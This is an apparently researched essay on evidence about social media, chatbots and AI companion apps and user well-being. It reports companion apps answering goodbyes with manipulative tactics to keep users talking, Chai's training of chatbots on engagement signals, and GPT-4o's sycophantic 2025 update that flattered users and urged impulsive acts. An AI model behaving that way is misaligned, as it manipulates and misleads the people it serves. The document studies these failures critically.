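A lawsuit by American school districts made public a deactivation study that Meta had run. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on "Project Mercury", in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) describes the project as covering Instagram too. According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

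The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work, blamed the result on media coverage of the company, and told Congress it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The filing quotes a staff researcher who insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotes. In a later thread, reported by Fast Company, he said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", in which people who believe Facebook is bad for them expect to feel better without it and then say that they do.

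Stone's objection is reasonable and applies to every study of this kind, but Allcott and colleagues have tested it. At the end of their 2018 experiment, they asked participants what they thought the researchers wanted to show. Most thought the researchers had no agenda or weren't sure. Those who thought the aim was to make Facebook look bad didn't report clearly larger benefits from quitting. This makes it less likely that participants were trying to please the researchers, though their own expectations about quitting may still have affected their answers.

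Meta's finding is in the same direction as that of the 2020 election experiment, which Meta helped run, so it is unsurprising. Without effect sizes or the number of participants, Project Mercury adds little to what outside researchers already knew about Facebook. It matters more as evidence of how the company handled unwelcome results. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that other unredacted documents show Meta rejected internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health.

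### When Facebook arrived on campus

Facebook's early history provides evidence about the effects of starting to use a product rather than stopping. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages in 2004 and 2005, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used this schedule to estimate how its arrival affected students' mental health. If mental health worsens at colleges that have just received Facebook, but not at colleges that don't have it yet, Facebook is a likely cause. Allcott and colleagues report that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, an effect about 40% larger than the improvement in mood from quitting Facebook in 2020.

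This is a quasi-experiment, because Facebook's founders chose the order in which colleges got access and researchers didn't assign it at random. The estimate could be wrong if colleges that received Facebook early were already changing in some other way. But the study avoids two weaknesses of deactivation trials. Students hadn't used Facebook before, so earlier use couldn't affect the result. Facebook also reached whole campuses, so the estimate includes how classmates' use affected students, which a trial that removes one person at a time leaves out.

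But Facebook had no news feed in those years, so the students can't have been harmed by a feed ranked to hold their attention. If the estimate is right, a social network can make people feel worse even when it isn't optimized for engagement, perhaps because they compare themselves with others. The harm from today's feeds could be larger or smaller, and we can't tell which from the rollout.

The evidence on younger teenagers is thin. All the trials Burnell and colleagues pooled used students or adults, with an average age of 23. The British government commissioned pilots with 13- to 17-year-olds, including one that limited use to 15 minutes a day. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) is a qualitative study of the participants' experiences, so it can't estimate an average effect. Nowak's *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (2026) describes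 Australia's ban for under-16s as an experiment begun without clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to chatbots in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned half to stop for fourteen days and the other half to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected messages that people sent to ChatGPT from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

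People who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They met others in person more often (0.18) and reported more social support (0.10). The gap in time spent socializing widened over the two weeks, though its average could have been due to chance. They worked about as many hours as the comparison group. Their mood and general well-being didn't change detectably.

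Some participants explained the change by saying they had asked relatives for recipes and colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. But only about 8% of those who described their social lives mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42% had noticed little or no change. The effect was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but it didn't depend on how much time they spent with it each day, so daily usage figures may be a poor guide to a chatbot's social harm.

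Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16, and those who had stopped also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. They said they were using AI less, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference between the groups. People in the 2018 Facebook experiment may also have overstated how much they cut back afterward.

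The loneliness result needs to be replicated. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more, and when a study detects an effect much smaller than it was designed to find, luck may have inflated the estimate. About 26% of the comparison group didn't complete the final survey, compared with 14% of those who stopped for two weeks. If the people who left the comparison group were less lonely than those who stayed, stopping would look better than it was. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts and got similar results, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

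If the result holds up, the harm differs from the one critics of feeds have in mind, because it doesn't depend on anyone being hooked. An assistant that answers well at any hour removes a reason to call a sister, and each user may be right to prefer the quicker answer every time. The trial didn't measure what people lost by stopping, such as the quality of their work, so it can't show whether they were better off overall. It also didn't test companion apps, since nobody was given a chatbot for company.

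### What small averages mean

Individual effects can vary widely around an average gain of 0.06 standard deviations. One user in ten might gain 0.6 while the others gain nothing, or large gains and losses might nearly cancel out. In the 2018 experiment, opinions about whether the break from Facebook had been good for them varied more among people who had been off for four weeks than among people who had been off for a day. A small average is therefore weak evidence about whether a platform has seriously harmed a particular child.

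The results are a problem for the view that using a product shows that it benefits you. If people use Facebook because it makes their lives go better, those who stop should feel worse, but on average they felt slightly better. Yet after four weeks away, they still wanted a substantial payment to stay off it. Allcott and colleagues think it isn't clear whether people's reports of their well-being or the prices they ask are the better guide to welfare. People may reasonably want things from Facebook that don't lift their mood, such as news or word of a friend's new baby. The results do rule out the assumption that someone who asks for $100 to give up Facebook for a month gets $100 worth of happiness from using it.

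Even if people use these products more than they want to, quitting need not make them much better off. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform that maximizes session length leaves its users almost indifferent between using it and quitting, which is roughly what the trials found. To detect the time users waste, researchers would have to compare the present feed with one that is less tempting to keep scrolling. The small effects in the trials don't rule out the model, but they don't confirm it either, because the trials would have found the same if Facebook mattered little to people's happiness.

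Deactivation trials are a poor test of the view that users trap one another. If they do, someone who leaves while others stay should be worse off. Participants weren't worse off on average, but they kept Messenger, knew they would be back within weeks and had a good excuse for their absence. People who expected to lose the most by leaving could also stay out of the trial by asking for more money than the researchers were offering. The college rollout comes closer to a test because whole campuses joined at once. Its estimated effect is in the direction the trap argument predicts, but it isn't large.

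For a hedonist, the daily text messages matter most because they asked people how they felt at that moment, and those answers barely changed. The gains were clearer when people looked back over four weeks, but people who feel virtuous about a month off Facebook may remember it as better than it felt. On a hedonist account, then, the evidence that Facebook harms the average adult is weak, and the evidence that it makes them happier is even weaker.

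On the informed-desire account, the best evidence is what people chose after trying life both with and without Facebook. About 80% approved of their break, yet almost all of them went back, most intending to use Facebook less. This is what we would expect if, on reflection, they wanted to use it in moderation. Neither the company's usage figures nor a trial that allows only normal use or none can measure that preference.

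On an objective-list theory, whether people are better off depends on which goods are on the list and which product they quit. Leaving Facebook gave people more time with friends and family but made them less informed about the news. Leaving Instagram mostly led people to spend more time on other apps. Giving up ChatGPT led people to spend more time with others but didn't make them measurably happier, which is a clear gain only on an objective-list theory.

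## Companion apps: do longer conversations serve the user?

The ChatGPT users in Zhao and colleagues' trial mostly wanted help with tasks. Companion apps offer conversation with an AI character presented as a friend, partner or confidant, so the conversation itself is the product. This makes session length harder to interpret. Someone who spends an hour asking a chatbot how to fix a tap has probably had poor service, but an hour spent talking with a friend is often worthwhile.

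Replika gives each user a single companion. Character.AI offers millions of characters, many of them created by users, and Chai is a smaller rival. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) lists advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases as the ways such apps make money. Advertising brings in more the longer people stay on the app, and subscription income depends on renewals. If a subscription costs $10 a month and 20% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays five months and pays $50. Halving the cancellation rate doubles that to $100.

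Under a flat subscription, long conversations cost the company money because every reply uses computing power. The company has reason to want them only if people who talk for longer also stay subscribed for longer. Companion apps tend to have sessions about as long as those of games but lose many of their users over time, so long sessions don't always come with long subscriptions.

### How Chai trained its chatbots to hold attention

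Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, used its customers' behaviour to choose what its chatbots said. The models are tiny by today's standards, but the paper sets out the whole method:

1. **Start with a chatbot.** The company took GPT-J, an openly available language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature. Ordinary dialogue had made it bland.
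2. **Label old replies by what users did next.** One label counted a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages, and two worked best. Another counted a reply as satisfactory if the user didn't press the button to regenerate it. A third used star ratings.
3. **Train a reward model.** A second, smaller model learned to predict from the recent conversation whether a reply would earn the label.
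4. **Reject low-scoring replies.** For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app showed the user only the one with the highest predicted score.

Nobody had to read and grade the replies, so Chai could train on millions of them. In a 30-day A/B test on new users, the company compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
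|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, the approach lengthened conversations by up to 70%, but the largest individual increase the paper reports is about 54%, and that was partly due to a switch to a different chatbot. The retention figures are relative, so if 10% of new users were still active on day 30 without a reward model, a 30% increase would raise that to 13%.

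The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention the least. A product team judging by length would have picked the model in the first row, though it brought back far fewer people a month later than the others did. A reward model trained to predict the top rating of four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Use, approval and retention therefore favoured different replies, even though a company can measure all three from its own data.

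Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it longer and come back more often. They measured conversation length, regenerated replies, star ratings and retention. They didn't ask whether users felt less lonely, had meant to stop earlier or were glad they had spent the time. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a 23.6% longer conversation could mean the chatbot held the reflective self's interest for longer or that it became more moreish.

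The first label can also favour replies that delay a goodbye. Suppose a user types that she is going to bed, the chatbot wishes her good night, and she leaves. Because she sent nothing more, "good night" is marked as a failure. If the chatbot had asked whether she was cross with it, and she had sent two messages to reassure it, that reply would have been marked as a success. A reward model trained on millions of such endings could come to score such replies higher, even if nobody at the company had thought about goodbyes.

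### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of real chatbot conversations and found that between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations included a farewell. In very long conversations, the share could exceed half. They then audited six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play a user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, and two people classified the 1,200 replies.

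In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. (The abstract of the paper's first version gave 43%.) The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used one. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others were to imply that leaving would hurt the companion, demand an answer, hint at something the user would miss, or describe physically holding the user back.

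The researchers tested whether such replies work by paying 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. In the paper's last experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that behaved like that.

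| Reply to the farewell | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

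All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. The researchers asked participants how the chatbot's reply had made them feel and tested which feelings explained the extra use. Curiosity explained it for the "one more thing" tactic, while enjoyment didn't explain it for any tactic. Anger explained some of the extra messages for every tactic, as people wrote back to complain or correct the chatbot. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. The tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

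The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote at least one more message. In 75.4% of them the user said again that they wanted to leave, and in 42.8% the user was polite about it. One participant, whose companion repeatedly told her how much it needed her company, reassured it that it had been "more than enough". These extra messages are poor evidence that the users wanted to keep talking.

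One defence of revealed preference is that people correct their larger mistakes by abandoning products that treat them badly, but the figures on quitting weaken it. People probably would abandon an app that sent clingy messages or ordered them to stay. But "one more thing", the tactic that held people longest, didn't make them more inclined to quit, so a company that kept it and dropped the clumsy tactics would gain use without losing customers. A defender could reply that people don't object to it because it takes about a minute and does little harm, which could be true even if the company gains from it. However, the quitting figures come from people imagining an app they had never used.

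The audit doesn't show that anyone designed the replies to manipulate. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they come from developers' instructions, from training for engagement or from something the models learned in other ways. Character.AI and its rivals host characters that act out dramas, so a reply in which a character grabs your arm may simply imitate fiction. This explanation fits Replika less well, since it offers one companion that the company created itself. Training for engagement could produce such replies, as described above, but Chai, the company known to have used that method, had the lowest rate of the five. Flourish shows that a companion can avoid these tactics, but it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras, so we can't tell whether its design or its incentives made the difference.

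The experiment has its own limits. Participants had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes, were paid to do so, and said goodbye because they were instructed to. A lonely person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find a plea to stay much harder to refuse, or might have learned to ignore it. The neutral reply also gave people nothing to answer, while a promise of one more thing gives anyone a reason to wait. The results show that a reply can delay someone who has already decided to leave, but not how much of the time people spend on companion apps comes from such delays.

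### Do companions relieve loneliness?

Some of the same researchers had already found benefits. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after spending 15 minutes on a randomly assigned activity.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a companion chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
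| Talking to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot helped about as much as a human stranger did, and the change on YouTube could have been due to chance. Each group had only 37 to 58 people, because the researchers excluded about half of those they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey. The results held when the researchers included those people.

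In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, a warm companion chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while a formal assistant built on the same model reduced it by 2.1 and a chatbot limited to grammar and arithmetic didn't reduce it at all. The companion helped more mainly because it made people feel heard. Warmth presumably also helps keep people talking, so a company that optimizes for engagement may sometimes produce a more comforting companion.

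It is less clear whether the relief lasts. De Freitas and colleagues had 314 people talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. On average, their loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 during a session, and it fell on every one of the seven days. Over the whole week, though, loneliness declined at least as fast in a comparison group that only filled in the daily survey. So people felt better after each session, but there was no sign that the relief built up. The abstract of a later version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes the effect as "momentary reductions". A hedonist would still count these as a benefit, just as a painkiller that works every evening does some good even if it cures nothing.

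This study also offers the most direct evidence that longer conversations help, since people who sent more messages had larger drops in loneliness. But the difference was tiny (0.08 points per message) and barely statistically significant. Enjoying the conversation may also have led people both to write more and to feel better.

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested for a lasting effect by randomly assigning 296 first-term university students to spend two weeks texting another first-year student daily, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam daily, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other two groups. Sam did improve students'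 mood more than the journal did, and expressed more empathy than the human partners.

The students were free to continue after the trial ended. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that those with a human partner were the most likely to do so, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with the journal. Retention was therefore highest for the option that helped most. It was also higher for the chatbot than for the journal, which had done just as much for loneliness but less for mood. The researchers caution that first-year students are surrounded by potential friends, and that a companion might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

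Li suggests that Sam fell short because a chatbot gives its users no chance to support it in return. On an objective-list theory that counts friendship as a good, this matters regardless of users' loneliness scores, because friendship usually involves caring for someone as well as feeling cared for. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist quoted by Fortune (2026), goes further, saying that talking to a chatbot creates no meaningful connection because "there's nothing there". A companion that makes people feel heard when nobody is listening is a little like Nozick's experience machine, and hedonists can answer both objections in the same way. Unlike people in the machine, users of a companion app generally know what they are talking to and can leave whenever they like.

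### Does wanting a companion outlast liking it?

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this pattern in a trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

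The researchers varied how much the chatbot acted as if it were seeking a relationship with the user. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to warmth, humour, claims to have feelings and interest in the user, then added or subtracted measured amounts of it. This produced five versions of one chatbot, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. Each participant talked to only one version.

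At the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired slightly of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. But the warm versions left people an average of six points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. People who had used them were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. The moderately friendly version had the strongest effects, and the most intense one put people off.

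When Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their ratings changed, 23% had come to want the AI more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking versions of the AI produced only one extra case for every 23 people compared with the cold versions, so most of the 23% would probably have shown the pattern anyway. Sadness also rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and being sorry that something is ending isn't a sign of addiction.

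After a month, using a warm version rather than a cold one had made no clear difference to people's emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04, which could be chance). People assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The warm versions lifted people's mood more during conversations, but that effect faded.

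The same feature raised demand for AI companionship without improving participants' health. A company that saw only people's wish to continue would conclude that the warm versions served them better. The trial provides little evidence about committed users of companion apps, because it used a general-purpose model and short, scheduled sessions with a cross-section of the public, most of whom hadn't gone looking for a companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested the companion app Replika, comparing three weeks of daily chats with word games. It found no significant overall effect on people's social health, but with 183 participants it could easily have missed a small one.

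### Are heavy users lonelier because of the app?

The trials above assigned people a chatbot or a particular version of one, but most of the alarming findings about companion apps come from comparing people who chose to use them a lot with people who chose to use them less.

The best-known example is a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Those who used it most ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants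 chose how much more than the minimum to use it, so heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week, for example, might have both talked to ChatGPT more and become lonelier. Because everyone in the study used a chatbot, it also can't show whether ChatGPT made the average participant more or less lonely.

The randomized part of the experiment is more reassuring. The engaging voice raised use to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. The March 2025 text reports that people with this voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for time spent. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, another version, reports in its abstract that the assigned conditions had no significant effects. By either account, the voice that held people longest did not leave them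 worse off on average, though two extra minutes a day may be too few to do much harm.

Following people for longer can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries repeatedly over a year. When people felt more emotionally isolated, they later used chatbots more for company, and when they used chatbots more, they later felt more isolated. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small. The link from chatbot use to later isolation appeared on a single survey question but not on a broader measure of social connection, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Folk compares chatbots to "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than human company.

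Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. This fits the idea that companions displace friends, but the link is weak. Through reduced socializing, chatbot use one standard deviation above average was associated with well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The researchers also measured socializing and well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot instead.

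Averages may hide a group that fares worse. An earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by the same team, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), found that heavy use was associated with higher well-being among people who took pride in it or found it meaningful, and with lower well-being among people with few friends, especially those who had come for companionship. Hours of use alone therefore might not show whether a user is doing well. To tell, a company would have to learn about the rest of the user's life.

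The evidence on suicide and severe distress is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. If even a few of them are right, the app helped them more than a loneliness scale could show. But researchers at Aalto University found that Replika users' posts on Reddit came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. People they interviewed had often turned to a companion after a bereavement or break-up. The researchers used statistical matching to allow for such differences, but matching people by their Reddit posts may miss a divorce that someone never wrote about.

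### When a companion changes

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its app. About half its users reportedly considered their companion a romantic partner, and many said the update had made their companion cold or turned it into someone else. De Freitas and colleagues describe their reactions as similar to grief. The next month, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. Users of GPT-4o protested in similar terms when OpenAI withdrew the model in 2025.

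Grief like this shows that the companion mattered to people, but not that it made them better off. Derek Parfit's imaginary drug gives no pleasure, yet its users would also be distraught if the supply stopped.

An interest in keeping a companion is different from an interest in acquiring one. Once a widower has talked to the same character every evening for two years, losing it suddenly will hurt him. Hedonists and desire theorists would both count that as a real loss, so he has a genuine interest in the company not changing the character overnight. Whether he should have started depends on what those evenings replaced. The companion may have been good for him by both theories if he would otherwise have sat alone, but it may not have been if he would have played cards with his neighbours, even though his grief at losing it would be just as strong.

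On the informed-desire account, what he wants also matters. The app can give him a pleasant conversation about his day, but if he wants someone to care about him and the app has no feelings, that desire goes unmet however satisfied he feels. Many users seem to have mixed views of their companions. In a poll of companion users by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), many said they would feel a personal loss if their AI disappeared. More than a third also said it agreed with them too much, and a majority expected AI to deepen isolation and loneliness.

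Companies benefit when users become attached to a companion app, whether or not it is good for them, because attached users are slow to cancel. That gives companies a reason to encourage attachment, so users may reasonably want protections such as notice of major changes or a way to take their conversation history elsewhere.

### Rules for companion apps

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

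An early draft of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed those restrictions. The final law deals mainly with deception and suicide. It doesn't stop a companion from answering a goodbye with "one more thing". A reminder every three hours would have made little difference in the trials described here, where most people talked for less than half an hour a day.

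In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. If the companies measured well-being at all, the orders could produce internal records of how changes to a companion affected both use and well-being, which outside researchers lack.

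Character.AI went further than either required. Facing lawsuits from the families of teenagers who had died or come to harm, it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month, and limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. The company gave up a lot of engagement, which suggests that legal and public pressure can outweigh the incentive to keep people talking. But a teenager who loses access to Character.AI can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot. Among the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' survey who had used AI for company or emotional support, 68% had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an app made for companionship.

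## The 2025 ChatGPT rollback: do users' ratings track their interests?

Chai trained its companions to keep people talking, whereas general-purpose chatbots learn more from approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. Approval seems a better proxy for users' interests, because a user who rates an answer has at least judged it. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings in a new way to train GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. It began withdrawing the updated model three days after release.

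According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

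Users had complained from the start that ChatGPT was absurdly sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had improved the model's personality but admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise. By Monday he was calling it "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

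OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second post, OpenAI acknowledged that besides complimenting users, the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### How training combines reward signals

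OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers, then tunes it with several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had reason to think it would help, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable of two answers. The company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

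Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. The model drafts a candid reply that explains the flaw and a flattering one that praises the plan and barely mentions the flaw. One signal scores each reply's quality and another predicts approval, both from 0 to 1.

| | Quality | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If approval has a weight of *w* and quality has the rest, the total scores are:

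candid = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply wins when 0.6*w* is greater than 0.2, or when approval carries more than a third of the weight. At a weight of 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though quality still counts for more than approval. Training repeats this comparison over many prompts, so the model learns a general habit of flattery that nobody asked for.

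OpenAI doesn't attribute the problem to the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined.

That could happen with the same invented numbers. If the weight on approval rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the candid reply still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. If the weight stays at 0.2 but better memory lets the model flatter people more personally, the flattering reply's predicted approval rises from 0.9 to 1, and the candid reply still wins, by 0.74 to 0.68. With both changes, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.71, even though a company that tested each change separately would have approved both.

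### Why the checks didn't stop the release

OpenAI tested the update in four ways before releasing it:

- **Offline evaluations** scored the model on prepared tasks such as maths, coding and general conversation. The results looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
- **Safety evaluations** dealt mostly with malicious users who might try to get dangerous help, though they also covered questions about suicide and health.
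- **A/B tests** gave the new model to a small number of users and recorded their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it partly measured approval, which training had already rewarded the model for winning. The offline and safety evaluations didn't depend on approval, but they didn't measure sycophancy. The only evidence against the update was the expert testers' impression, whereas the other tests had produced numbers. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was giving the metrics more weight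 than the testers' judgment.

A later New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the company had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and that one, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Counting return visits can expose some tricks that merely lengthen a session, but here it favored the same version that users preferred.

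The two accounts differ on how specific the internal warnings were. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, the company had a more specific warning than it admitted. In both accounts, people inside OpenAI objected, and the company gave the numbers more weight than their objections.

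OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Sycophancy was already a well-known danger, which a researcher had described in 2021 and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for in 2022. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and other researchers found that language models tended to give answers that users rated highly rather than true ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, describes this finding.

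### The version that came back

The rollback, which people regard as the fix, restored a late-March version known as GG that was also somewhat sycophantic. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. A corporate recruiter in Toronto came to believe, with the chatbot's encouragement, that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August.

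The update of 25 April can't explain most of this, because it was available for only a few days and Altman was already receiving strange emails from users in March. The cases are better evidence about months of agreeable versions than about one bad release. But nearly 50 cases among hundreds of millions of users aren't enough to establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because journalists can find only the cases that somebody reports, and some of the users involved might have become ill anyway.

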